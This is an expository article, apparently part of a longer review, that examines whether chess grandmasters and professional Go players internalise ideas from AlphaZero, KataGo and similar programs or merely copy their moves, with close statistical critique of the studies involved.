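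The researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger player can expect to score about 61%. They kept positions where the two versions preferred different moves, because these were more likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

### Teaching a weaker network first

For each concept vector, Schut and colleagues looked for *prototypes*, positions in which the same inequalities hold. In one, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack, but AlphaZero plays the queen to c1 and begins to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers say this slow plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage. If the vector represents a real idea, studying some of its prototypes should help a learner with the others.

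They tested this on a network before they tried it on people. The finished AlphaZero was the teacher, and the student was a version saved earlier in its training. They measured how often the two agreed with

overlap = (test positions where both give the same move the highest probability) / (all test positions).

As the student, they chose the latest saved version with an overlap below 0.2. It could already play chess but seldom found the moves that the concept called for. They then divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and adjusted the student to reduce

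Σ KL(π_t(x), π_s(x)),

where x runs over the training positions, and π_t and π_s are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to each move. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If the teacher gives two moves 80% and 20% while the student gives them 50% each, it is about 0.19.

After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student did as well on held-out prototypes as AlphaZero would after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

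A weak student might improve after any lessons from a much stronger teacher. The researchers therefore trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and tested all the students on both the concept's prototypes and random positions. Students trained on random positions improved much less on the prototypes than students trained on the concept. They also improved less on random positions, so the lessons about one concept had taught something about chess more generally.

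This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The published paper links that figure to the rule that the student's overlap must start below 0.2. Some rejected vectors may therefore have represented ideas too familiar to the earlier network, rather than ideas it could not learn.

### Comparing concepts with human games

A concept can be useful and teachable without being new to people. To look for new ones, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered in each set. In layer 19, the count was 7,857 for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, and in layer 23 it was 6,544 and 6,771. They took the difference as a sign that AlphaZero's games contained something the human games did not, and then searched those two layers for concepts.

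They then scored each concept vector v by how well it could be rebuilt from the main directions in each set:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖².

The hᵢ are directions from human games, the aᵢ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and both sums use the same number of directions, k. The coefficients β and γ minimise each error. For example, let v be (3, 4), and suppose the only human direction is (1, 0) and the only AlphaZero direction is (0, 1). The human direction leaves an error of 4² = 16 and AlphaZero's leaves 3² = 9, so the novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried.

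The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty filter.

A positive score can overstate an idea's novelty. The vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's own games, which may make them easier to rebuild from those games. The filter also depends on what grandmasters have played, and people know many ideas that they rarely use. Game records don't show the moves a grandmaster considered and rejected.

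### Four grandmasters and three phases

The four participants were among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two studied the same set. The study covered 13 concepts in all.

1. In phase one, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, which made 12 or 16.
2. In phase two, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's solutions and some of its lines.
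3. In phase three, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random. They didn't tell the players which puzzles belonged together or what any concept was supposed to be. The paper's total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player apparently counts puzzles again when they reappear in phase two, so each player would have seen 24 to 32 different positions.

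In the preprint, Schut and colleagues allowed two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. A player with 12 puzzles had about ten minutes per puzzle in the tests and five minutes to study each solution. A correct move counted as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong, which gave some protection against lucky guesses.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change in percentage points |
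|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 6 |
| Total, by arithmetic | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 21 |

The published paper lists the fourth player's second score as 7 out of 15, but its reported improvement of 6 percentage points matches 7 out of 16. If 15 were correct, the total would be 24 out of 51, or 47%.

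### How uncertain the improvement is

If we treat the puzzles as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the overall improvement runs from about 3 to 39 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because puzzles solved by the same player or based on the same concept are not independent. The overall improvement also depends heavily on the first grandmaster. The other three improved from 13 to 19 out of 40, or 15 percentage points, with an interval from about −6 to 36. Discarding the best result would be unfair, but this calculation shows how little data there is.

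All four players improved, but this is limited evidence that the teaching worked. If it had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16.

Schut and colleagues also report the results by concept. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles, with a standard error of 0.12. A standard error estimates how much an average would vary if researchers repeated the study, and this one looks too small. The total gain was 11 puzzles. The most even set of results that fits these figures has five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three concepts with no change and two losses of one. That set would give a standard error of about 0.32 and a p-value of about 0.02, so the improvement would still be significant. If the two losses were of two puzzles each, the standard error would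 be at least 0.42 and the p-value about 0.07.

The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one. That is fair. The results make it likely that the players improved on this kind of puzzle, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

### One concept learned and two that went badly

The clearest success involved the concept behind the bishop move to g5. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of its four puzzles in phase one and two of the four new ones in phase three. In the bishop puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a pawn move that later makes a queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, from much later in a game, AlphaZero moves the queen to d2, brings its rooks into play and, in one line, sacrifices a pawn by pushing it to b4, close to its own king. The grandmaster missed this plan too. After seeing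 the analysis, they called the queen move useful because it stops a black knight from reaching e4 and protects a pawn, but described the later push to b4 as "not natural".

These two positions look different, so remembering how the first looked would help a player little in solving the second. If the puzzles in phase three were equally varied, remembering similar-looking positions is a poor explanation for the improvement.

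However, it is hard to say what the grandmaster learned. The researchers describe the concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They admit it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. When they compared the vector with vectors for ideas people already use, they found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but many chess plans involve one or the other. A description this broad does not tell a player when to look for the queen sacrifice and when to develop the bishop normally.

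Players did worse on two other concepts after studying AlphaZero's solutions. The researchers say that uneven puzzle difficulty, concepts that are harder to teach, and overthinking may have affected performance. Overthinking is plausible, since a player who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions may distrust a natural move even when it is right.

Chance could also explain these failures. Suppose a player can solve three of a concept's eight puzzles and learns nothing in phase two. If the researchers divide the eight puzzles at random, the player's score will fall half the time and rise half the time. About one time in 14, it will rise from zero to three. Chance could also have contributed to the successes, although its effects tend to even out over 13 concepts.

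### Finding the move and choosing it

In their preprint, Schut and colleagues found that players sometimes named AlphaZero's move in their comments but did not choose it. In those puzzles, the players had thought of the move but misjudged it or trusted another one more, which complicates the idea of teaching grandmasters something new.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a 2024 post on the chess site Lichess, raises the related doubt that grandmasters may know the idea behind the bishop puzzle and simply miss a move in their calculations. Provoking a pawn weakness is an old idea, as the researchers say. The hard part is seeing, several moves earlier, that the weakened pawn will allow White to give up the queen.

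Players who already know the idea can still learn from AlphaZero when to use it. That would count as internalisation if they learned which features of a position make the idea worth using. But they might have learned only that the surprising move is usually right in this experiment.

A player could score higher by rejecting the most natural move, without learning any concept. Suppose a player always narrows a puzzle down to three moves, one of which is AlphaZero's, and the most natural of the three is right 25% of the time. Always picking the natural move would score 25%, while rejecting it and choosing at random between the other two would score half of the remaining 75%, or 37.5%. For a player whose natural move was never right, the same method would raise the score from 0% to 50%, and the first grandmaster's score rose from 0% to 42%.

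The researchers acknowledge that phase two may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. They think this matters less for top players, who routinely look for such moves anyway. Priming may not have helped these players find the moves, but the comments suggest that they had sometimes already considered the move and needed only a little more confidence to play it, which priming could have given them. The rule about wrong reasoning weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a world champion can often give a good reason for a move after deciding to trust it.

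### The comparison that only the network had

The student network's training included the comparison that the human study needed.

| Material studied | Material in the test | Student network | Grandmasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of a concept | New prototypes of the same concept | Yes | Yes |
| Prototypes of a concept | Random AlphaZero positions | Yes | No |
| Random AlphaZero positions | Prototypes of the concept | Yes | No |
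| Random AlphaZero positions | Other random AlphaZero positions | Yes | No |

Without the third row, we can't tell whether the grandmasters needed examples of particular concepts or would have improved just as much after an hour with any of AlphaZero's surprising moves. The study also had no untaught group, so part of the gain may have come from practice with the puzzle format. The network's results show that a weaker version of AlphaZero can learn something specific from the prototypes, but they don't show whether the same is true of grandmasters, who start with different knowledge and learn in a different way. The network also improved on random positions after studying a concept, which suggests that some of what it learned from the prototypes was general.

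The simpler design made sense because very few people play at this level and their time is limited. The researchers gave each grandmaster different concepts because they could not know in advance which ones people could learn. Splitting the four participants to create a comparison group would have left two in each group. But the researchers could have tested each player on concepts that the player had not studied, which would have taken more of the players' time but required no extra participants.

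Another limitation of the test was that every puzzle was a prototype, so the concept was always supposed to apply. A player who had learned to provoke a weakness and then sacrifice the queen would never have met a near-miss pair in which the sacrifice fails, so they could have applied the idea far too often and still received full marks.

### When only AlphaZero's move is correct

Schut and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved only if the grandmaster found AlphaZero's solution. They explain in the preprint that they did not restrict the puzzles to positions with a single good move. A reasonable alternative therefore received the same mark as a blunder.

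As with an endgame table, matching the machine's moves is a poor measure of skill, and here it can also overstate improvement. If AlphaZero gives its own move a 62% chance of winning and the grandmaster's move 61%, a player who learns to prefer AlphaZero's move gains a full mark but only one percentage point in the chance of winning. The player has learned to predict AlphaZero but doesn't play noticeably better chess. In the prototype with the queen move to c1, however, only one plan keeps the advantage, so finding it would be a real improvement.

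Measuring the loss from each move would separate these cases. It might also show that the first grandmaster chose several good moves in phase one despite scoring zero. Other researchers can't check this because Schut and colleagues withheld the players' individual answers to protect their privacy.

### Follow-up work

The puzzles are public, so other researchers could give them to new players, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the human study as of October 2026. Later work has focused on machines and their explanations.

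*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that the search for AlphaZero's concepts used only standard chess positions. This matters because a player's skill may depend on familiar arrangements of the pieces. The paper also discusses a chess network that reaches an Elo rating of 2750 in standard chess but falls towards amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. Grandmasters who had grasped one of AlphaZero's ideas should be able to use at least part of it in Chess960 positions. A tester would first have to confirm that the idea still works there, and AlphaZero's evaluations might be unreliable because it was not trained on Chess960.

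The grandmasters' task was also difficult because they had to work out each concept from unlabelled examples. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, try to produce the missing descriptions. Their method, BinProp, uses a language model to find properties that appear in one continuation of a game but not in another, then uses those properties to explain the better move. This comparison resembles the one used to find concept vectors, but it produces a sentence that a player can read.

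They score an explanation by how well its ideas generalise to new positions. Language models that were simply asked to explain a move did badly, often because they described surface features of the board. BinProp nearly tripled their average score and also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi. Scoring generalisation is a better standard than asking whether an explanation sounds convincing, since an explanation that fits only one position will score badly. But it tests the explanation, not the person who reads it. In the trial with electrical circuits, explanations that AI judges had rated highly did not measurably help people, so BinProp's explanations would need to be tested with chess players too.

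## Did professional Go players copy the machine?

Four grandmasters are too few to show whether experts in general learn from a machine or copy it. Go offers much more evidence, because databases contain tens of thousands of professional games from before and after strong programs appeared. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares players' moves in games from the last 300 years with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor. Agreement increased over that period and has risen steeply since the public gained access to such a program in 2017. The paper suggests that people may be copying the machine's solutions and continuing to use them.

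The *memorisation hypothesis* is that experts' improvement after strong AI appeared comes wholly from copying its moves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, using more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American, they started in 1950 because the modern rules date from that year. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work had found most of the learning from AI.

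### Measuring how good and how new a move is

To score a move, Shin and colleagues had the program KataGo choose its own move in the same position. They then compared the two moves' win probabilities, as KataGo estimated them:

decision quality index = 100 − (win probability of KataGo's move − win probability of the player's move).

If KataGo gives its own move a 54% chance of winning and the player's move 51.5%, the player's loss is 2.5 percentage points and the index is 97.5. If the player chooses KataGo's move, the index is 100, however easy the move was to find.

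The *novelty index* measures how early a game departs from every earlier game in the database. It is 60 minus the number of the first novel move, meaning the first move that produces a sequence, counted from the start of the game, that no earlier game contains. If some earlier game has the same first nine moves but none has the same first ten, the novel move is move 10 and the index is 50. The index tends to fall over the years because each new game is compared with more earlier games.

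In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, tuesdaybornwhale accepts that the study's first index more or less measures what it should, but finds the definition of novelty suspiciously simple. One weakness is that a game counts as new if the players reach a familiar position by playing the same moves in an unusual order.

Decision quality changed little between 1950 and 2016, which surprised the researchers. In the first ten moves, it seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen. The researchers speculate that players found better openings but dropped them because they couldn't fully appreciate the openings' value. After 2016 and 2017, quality rose sharply. Novelty also rose, although it usually drifts downward. A press summary quoted in *AI makes humans better*, a thread on a Go players' forum, puts the share of games with innovative strategies at 62% in 2016 and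 88% in 2018, but it doesn't define "innovative".

### How much the novel moves contributed

Shin and colleagues then used a regression to test whether novel moves had improved more than other moves. The regression compares moves at the same move number and accounts for differences between players. The table shows its estimates in percentage points, relative to non-novel moves played before strong AI.

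| | Before strong AI | After strong AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The novel move in each game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

After strong AI appeared, novel moves (those not found in earlier recorded games) improved by about half a point more than other moves. Novel moves had previously been worse than other moves, but this gap almost disappeared, shrinking to about 0.1 points.

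These moves can directly account for only a small part of the overall improvement, because each game has at most one. If one move in 60 improves by 1.11 points and the other 59 by 0.60, the average improvement is 0.61 points, and the novel moves contribute only 0.02 of that. They may have contributed more indirectly, since a novel move changes the board for every later move in the game. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

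### Moves that KataGo would not have chosen

If players had improved only by copying KataGo's preferred moves, their other moves would be no better than before. About 40% of the moves in the database match KataGo's choice. Shin and colleagues removed these and found a similar rise in quality among the remaining 60%.

Some of the remaining moves could still be copies. Professionals also study with other programs, such as Leela Zero, which may choose a different move in the same position. If KataGo estimates a 52% chance of winning for its own choice and 51.8% for Leela Zero's, a player who memorised Leela Zero's move loses only 0.2 percentage points. The test would count this as a good move that the player had not copied from the machine. The same is true if the player remembers KataGo's second choice.

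Copying can also raise the average quality of the moves that aren't copies. In an invented example, a player faces ten positions and matches KataGo in four. Of the other six moves, three lose 1 point each and three lose 5 points each, so the average loss on non-matching moves is 3 points. The player then memorises KataGo's answers to the three positions where they lost 5 points, and learns nothing else. Those moves now match KataGo and drop out of the comparison. The average loss on non-matching moves falls from 3 points to 1, although the player plays the three remaining positions exactly as before.

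Memorising the answers to the three positions where mistakes lose fewer points would have the opposite effect and raise the average loss to 5 points. But professionals review their worst mistakes most carefully, so they are more likely to memorise those corrections. We can't tell from the published averages how much of the rise such memorising explains. Researchers could find out by taking opening positions that were common both before and after 2016 and checking whether players who did not choose KataGo's move chose better alternatives than before.

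### New boards with familiar corners

More than half of all novel moves come before move 10, and by move 21 about 99% of games differ from every earlier game on record. A player who had memorised only whole sequences should therefore improve in the first 20 moves and hardly at all after that. Shin and colleagues divided the 60 moves into blocks of ten and found that move quality had also risen in moves 21 to 50. They report no such gain for moves 51 to 60.

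This is good evidence against memorising whole games from the first move, but Go players also learn sequences for a single corner. Suppose a player knows 20 corner sequences and any of them can occur in any corner. The four corners then allow 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations, compared with roughly 100,000 games in the database, and that is before counting the different orders in which the players could fill the corners. Almost every board could therefore be new by move 21 even if the player had memorised the play in all four corners. A player who recalls similar positions could rely on memory in even more new positions, because the corners would not have to match exactly.

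To test this, researchers could ignore the rest of the board and check whether the stones near each move match a corner sequence that a program had already played. If move quality also rose where there was no match, memorised corner sequences could not explain that rise.

A player who had memorised corner sequences would still need to work out which one suits the rest of the board. Cerioli and colleagues found that different parts of the board now affect one another more, so playing a fixed sequence in each corner should also be less effective than before. Professionals who rely on memorised corners probably also need some judgement about how to combine them.

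### Replies to an opponent's departure

A memorised line ends when either player plays a different move. If professionals were only copying, their next replies should not have improved. Shin and colleagues found that moves played immediately after an opponent first departed from KataGo's choice had improved too.

Their own example shows why a reply may require little understanding. Black and White each take a corner, as KataGo would. Black then takes a third corner, which KataGo would not do, and White replies by taking the fourth, a move any professional could find.

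Many of the real replies probably also come very early. If every move had a 40% chance of matching KataGo's, opponents would depart from KataGo's choices by their second move in 84% of games. The true chance varies from move to move, but the first departure will often lead to a position that professionals know well. A stricter test would use only departures after, say, move 20, and leave out the most common ones.

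Players can also prepare for departures from the main line. A modern analysis program shows its best reply to any move the user tries, and Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, has said that he uses one to predict his opponents' early moves. He could memorise replies to the likely departures as well as the main line.

### Copying as a source of new moves

Copying might also explain the rise in novelty, because a move that a player learned from a program can be new to the human record. If copying explained the rise, novel moves should come earlier only when they match the machine's choice. Shin and colleagues found that novel moves that differ from KataGo's choice also came earlier.

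But a copied move can lead to a new move later in the game. Suppose a player copies a program's sixth move, which people have played in only three earlier games. The opponent's ordinary seventh move may then be the first that no earlier game contains. That seventh move comes early and differs from KataGo's choice, but it is new because the sixth move was copied.

In their last test, the researchers had a program play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the database, dated just before strong AI appeared. If players had been repeating the machine's novel sequences, many of those sequences would now count as old and the rise in novelty would have shrunk, but it hardly changed.

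The added moves are enough for 10,000 games of 60 moves each, which is a large sample of how a program plays against itself. But professionals also ask programs what to do in positions from their own games, where a human opponent chose half the moves. A program that plays only itself might never reach those positions, so the test is better at detecting players who repeat complete machine games than players who memorise a program's replies to human moves.

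Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation alone cannot explain the rise in quality and novelty. Their evidence, especially the result for moves 21 to 50, supports this if players memorised whole-board sequences. It is much weaker if players combined corner patterns, prepared replies and near-copies.

### From AlphaGo's games to open analysis

In an earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) compared what players learned from two kinds of program, which appeared 19 months apart and gave players different material. They used Leela Zero to measure the loss in about 1.36 million moves that 357 Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020.

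| | AlphaGo | Leela Zero and similar programs |
|---|---|---|
| When it appeared | March 2016 | October 2017 |
| What players could see | The moves in its published games, including 50 games against itself | Several candidate moves with win probabilities, the expected continuations, and the cost of playing something else |
| Positions they could study | Those in the published games | Any position |
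| Change in loss over the first 50 moves | Very small | Large fall |

After AlphaGo's games appeared, players argued over the reasons for its moves but hardly improved. After the second release, they could try their own moves, see how the program would counter them, and check whether they had been too optimistic about a position. Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals improved only once they could observe the machine's "reasoning processes".

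Memorisation could also explain why players gained more from the second release, because it gave them far more to memorise. Win probabilities and continuations are outputs, just as moves are, and the new programs supplied them for any position a player entered. A player with an excellent memory and no interest in reasons would also have gained much more from Leela Zero than from AlphaGo's published games. To separate memorisation from understanding, researchers would need to give one group many moves without evaluations or continuations, and another group fewer moves with both.

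Players may also have had a strong program to use for the last eight months of the supposed AlphaGo-only period. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, date the first public program stronger than the best professionals to February 2017, when an update to the older program Leela adopted methods similar to AlphaGo's. Players' lack of improvement during that period is consistent with their having access to such a program if learning was slow at first. Choi and colleagues estimate that the gain over the earlier trend was only about 0.15 percentage points in the first quarter after Leela's update, but had reached 1.3 points by the end of 2019.

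### Players in military service

Many other things may have changed in professional Go after 2016, including training methods and the strength of opponents. Shin, Kim and Kim used players doing South Korea's compulsory military service as a comparison group. They could enter at most one tournament a month and had little opportunity to study with the new programs. The loss of these players did not change significantly over the period.

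The researchers compared how the two groups' losses changed from before March 2016. Between the releases, players outside the army improved by 0.08 percentage points more than those in service, a difference that is not statistically significant (standard error 0.13). After the second release, they improved by 0.28 points more, which is statistically significant (standard error 0.09).

However, this comparison can't show that the second release had a larger effect than the first. The 95% confidence interval for the earlier period runs from an improvement of 0.34 points to a decline of 0.18, which includes the later estimate of a 0.28-point improvement. The overall trend is better evidence of a difference between the releases, because the loss hardly moved before October 2017 and then fell markedly.

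Soldiers also play and practise less, which could hold them back whether or not they have access to AI. To check this, the researchers looked at players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, and found no significant effect of service on move quality. *Computers and chess masters*, a later review, treats the army comparison as evidence that AI drove the improvement. That seems reasonable, but the comparison shows only that access to AI helped, which it would do whether players copied the AI's moves or understood them.

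### Who improved, and when in the game

Choi and colleagues used Leela Zero to score 749,190 opening moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before the first strong public program was released, players lost an average of 2.47 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves. Afterwards they lost about 0.76 points less per move, an improvement of 31%. The researchers saw no such improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than the best professionals, so having a new computer opponent to practise against was not enough to improve play this way.

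Players at every level improved, and weaker players improved slightly more. Loss fell by up to 49% in the bottom tenths of players and by 45% in the top tenth. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower.

Age made a clearer difference. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, depending on the controls. Choi and colleagues argue that younger players are more willing and better able to use new technology, but the researchers had no records of who used a program or how often. Younger players may also find it easier to memorise openings, so the age difference fits either explanation.

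The researchers counted how often a player chose one of the program's top suggestions. This rate rose among younger players compared with older ones.

| Moves that count as a match | Extra increase among younger players, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The program's first choice | 3.1 |
| Any of its first three choices | 2.5 |
| Any of its first five choices | 1.8 |

Younger players' share of moves matching the program's first choice rose by 1.3 points more than their share of moves in its top five. They must have switched to the first choice partly from the second to fifth choices, which were often nearly as good. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that players learn the very best move. We would also expect this if players were copying the first suggestion on the screen, because a player who had learned what makes a move good would have less reason to prefer the first choice to an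 equally good second. This is some of the best evidence in the game records that players do some copying.

Younger players' advantage was largest in the opening. It averaged 0.20 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.05 over the first 180. These averages imply an advantage of about 0.02 points per move over moves 31 to 180, a tenth of the figure for the opening. The Korean study also found a clear improvement in moves 1 to 50 and none in moves 51 to 140.

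The memorisation hypothesis predicts an early gain that fades, since memorised patterns run out as the stones begin to interact. But the benefit of understanding might fade at the same stage. Choi and colleagues suggest that players relied most on conventional openings when the board was nearly empty and they could not evaluate the alternatives, so they had most to learn from a program there. In the middle of the game, close fighting requires players to calculate particular lines. Shin, Kim and Kim note that these positions vary so much between games that players may struggle to find any general principle in them. A player who understood KataGo's ideas about the opening might therefore gain little from them in such a fight.

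The pattern limits how much professionals can have internalised. If they had learned general principles that apply throughout the game, some improvement should appear after move 50, but the Korean records show none.

These studies also find different trends in variety. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined the first eight moves of nearly 70,000 professional games and concluded that AI had advanced knowledge while reducing diversity. This can be consistent with the rise in novelty, because players can depart from past games sooner and still play more like one another.

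### When the judge is also the teacher

The 2023 study rated professionals' moves with KataGo, a program that professionals also train with. If KataGo overrates some opening and players adopt it, their measured decision quality rises even though they have learned a mistake. Choi and colleagues used Leela Zero instead, but it learned in a similar way and may share some of KataGo's errors.

Such errors are probably small compared with the difference in strength. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. Programs this strong should evaluate most large differences between moves correctly. They may be less reliable when moves differ by a fraction of a point, and the improvement since 2016 averages less than one point per move.

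Game results offer a check that does not depend on a program's evaluations. Professionals cannot all win more often against each other, but one group can gain on another. Choi and colleagues report that younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. Some of this may reflect young players gaining experience while their older opponents declined. After adjusting for rankings and other differences, the researchers estimate an increase of 2.4 percentage points, and they attribute about 19% of it to better opening moves. The improvement that programs measure in the opening therefore seems to help players win slightly more often.

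A program's evaluations can be checked against confessions of cheating. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional used a program during an online match and later confessed. Shin, Kim and Kim found that she lost an average of 1.02 points per move over her first 50 moves in that game, compared with 2.35 in her other games. The measure can therefore detect a change in how someone plays. But the loss would be equally low whether a player had memorised the moves, understood them or read them from a screen. Undetected cheating may also have improved some scores after professional games moved online in 2020, though it can't explain the improvement in earlier years.

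According to Lantz's *go lives*, the professional Shin Jin-seo won two of three exhibition games against KataGo in 2026 with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. The games tested his skill directly, without depending on KataGo's evaluation of his moves. Lines memorised from even games would also have been less useful because the handicap stones changed the opening. He could have prepared handicap openings with KataGo, but he would still have had to play well for the rest of the game. Three games are a small sample, and we don't know how he would have done without years of studying with programs.

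## How expert communities take up machine strategies

John Roycroft's scores against the table for two bishops against a knight show what one specialist could do after months of study, but not whether anyone else could learn the ending from him. To judge that, we would need to know whether players who read his descriptions now win the ending, and whether they can teach it to others who have never seen the table.

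A record of many players over many years can show whether people change the strategies they learned from a machine, how they react when a new program's strategy differs from the old one's, and whether a strategy reaches learners who never used the machine.

Such a record can also make understanding seem more widespread in a community than it is. Suppose a tenth of professionals understand a new opening and the rest copy them. The tenth will invent variations and correct the textbooks, so the whole community will appear to understand the opening, although nine players in ten have only memorised it.

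### Signs of copying and signs of understanding

Researchers have no established list of signs for distinguishing these two kinds of spread. The table below is an original proposal based on the definitions of memorisation and internalisation.

| Where to look | If only outputs spread | If understanding spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of moves | Players repeat exact sequences from the machine's games | Players also make variations that no machine has shown them |
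| Play after a known sequence ends | Quality falls back to its old level | Part of the improvement remains |
| Arrival of a program with other preferences | Players switch to its moves at once | Players can explain what was wrong with the old choice, and keep what still works |
| Textbooks | Authors add new sequences | Authors change principles and explain when they apply |
| Teaching | Students need the program to correct them | Teachers can correct students without it |
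| Withdrawal of the machine | The strategy fades | People who never saw the machine still use it |

None of these signs is decisive alone. Fashions can change quickly without any machine, as they did in 1933 and 1934, when two young Go players introduced a new approach to the opening, called *shinfuseki* ("new openings") in Japanese. A history of the episode, also titled *Shinfuseki*, describes it as a sensation at the time. And a variation that looks like a player's own may come from a program the player consulted at home.

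Taking the machine away from experts would be the most informative test, at least where each new situation differs from the last. But no professional Go players have had KataGo taken away for a decade, so the game records can't show what would happen.

### The early corner invasion in Go

One of AlphaGo's best-known innovations is the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone on the third line from both edges, inside a corner where the opponent already has a stone. DeepMind (2017) described the idea in a post dated 10 April. Textbooks had long advised against the invasion in the opening. It secures the corner, but the usual sequence gives the opponent strong outside stones, which help control the rest of the board.

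AlphaGo invades the corner but leaves out some of the usual exchanges. This makes the corner slightly less safe, but the opponent gains less outside. The invader can protect the stones by escaping along the side or by finishing the corner sequence later, and can use one if the opponent prevents the other. DeepMind reported that at least one professional had tried this in an official game by the time of the post.

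A player who copied only the first stone of AlphaGo's invasion and then followed the textbook would give the opponent the advantage that had made the invasion unpopular. A player who knew why AlphaGo leaves out the exchanges could judge when to play them, for example when nearby stones have already blocked the escape. Counting early invasions would miss this difference. It would be more useful to compare how players continue when the escape is open and when it is blocked.

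Corner sequences found by Go programs have spread among professionals. In an interview printed by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver recalls that during its 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered patterns that people already played, then found variations they did not know. He says that professionals now study these variations and that they have become standard in top competitions. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large database of professional games, found that agreement with a program's moves rose steeply after 2016 in the first 50 moves of a game, but much less in later moves. It attributes the rise to imitation.

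Professionals also imitated Move 37. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), a paper on how meanings change, reports that they were experimenting with early fifth-line moves within months of the match. Commentators now treat such moves partly as references to AlphaGo's game. The paper predicts that this association will fade as the moves become ordinary. If it does, players may have found their own uses for the move, or they may only have forgotten where it came from.

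Cerioli and colleagues measured, over a longer period, how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. This dependence stayed roughly level from 1980 to 2007, began to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its pre-2008 level. Programs in 2008 were much weaker than professionals, so the rise probably did not begin because players were copying programs' moves.

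The later levelling-off may mean that players were doing more than following each new program, since mere followers should have kept changing their play as stronger programs appeared. But followers would also have settled down if the newer programs mostly agreed with the older ones about the opening.

Cerioli and colleagues also checked whether professionals had adopted the simplest habits of programs. Compared with people, a mixed group of tournament programs play farther from the previous move, closer to the edge, and less often in contact with enemy stones. Professionals have moved slightly in the opposite direction on all three measures since 2016. This rules out one crude kind of imitation, but that kind was not very likely because Leela Zero's habits were already close to those of human players.

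Some people have used Go programs to revise general principles. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2022), in *The Cost of Passing*, measured how much it costs a player to miss a turn:

cost of passing = expected lead before the move − expected lead after passing.

Leads are given in points for the player whose turn it is. KataGo estimates that passing on an empty board loses about 12 points. Go players traditionally valued a handicap stone, which has the same effect as making the opponent pass, at about 10. The loss from passing is usually 10 to 13 points early in the game, 7 to 12 in the middle, and below 7 in the endgame.

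Passing shifts the score margin by twice the value of having the move, because the player who passes loses that value and the opponent gains it. Suppose Black has 40 points of secure territory and White has 32, their other prospects are equal, and it is White's turn early in the endgame. If passing would shift the margin by 7 points, White can add 3.5 for having the move and 6.5 as compensation for starting second. White's total is 42, so White is about two points ahead.

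Players who know the typical costs can do this sum without a program, so the rule is more like a changed textbook principle than a copied sequence. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen didn't test whether the rule helps people estimate scores better. Finding the exact cost for a particular position still requires an engine.

### AlphaZero's rook's pawn in chess

Chess players at first had to learn from AlphaZero's games without being able to query the program itself. DeepMind published ten games in December 2017, after AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, the leading conventional program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. DeepMind published another 200 games a year later but never released the program.

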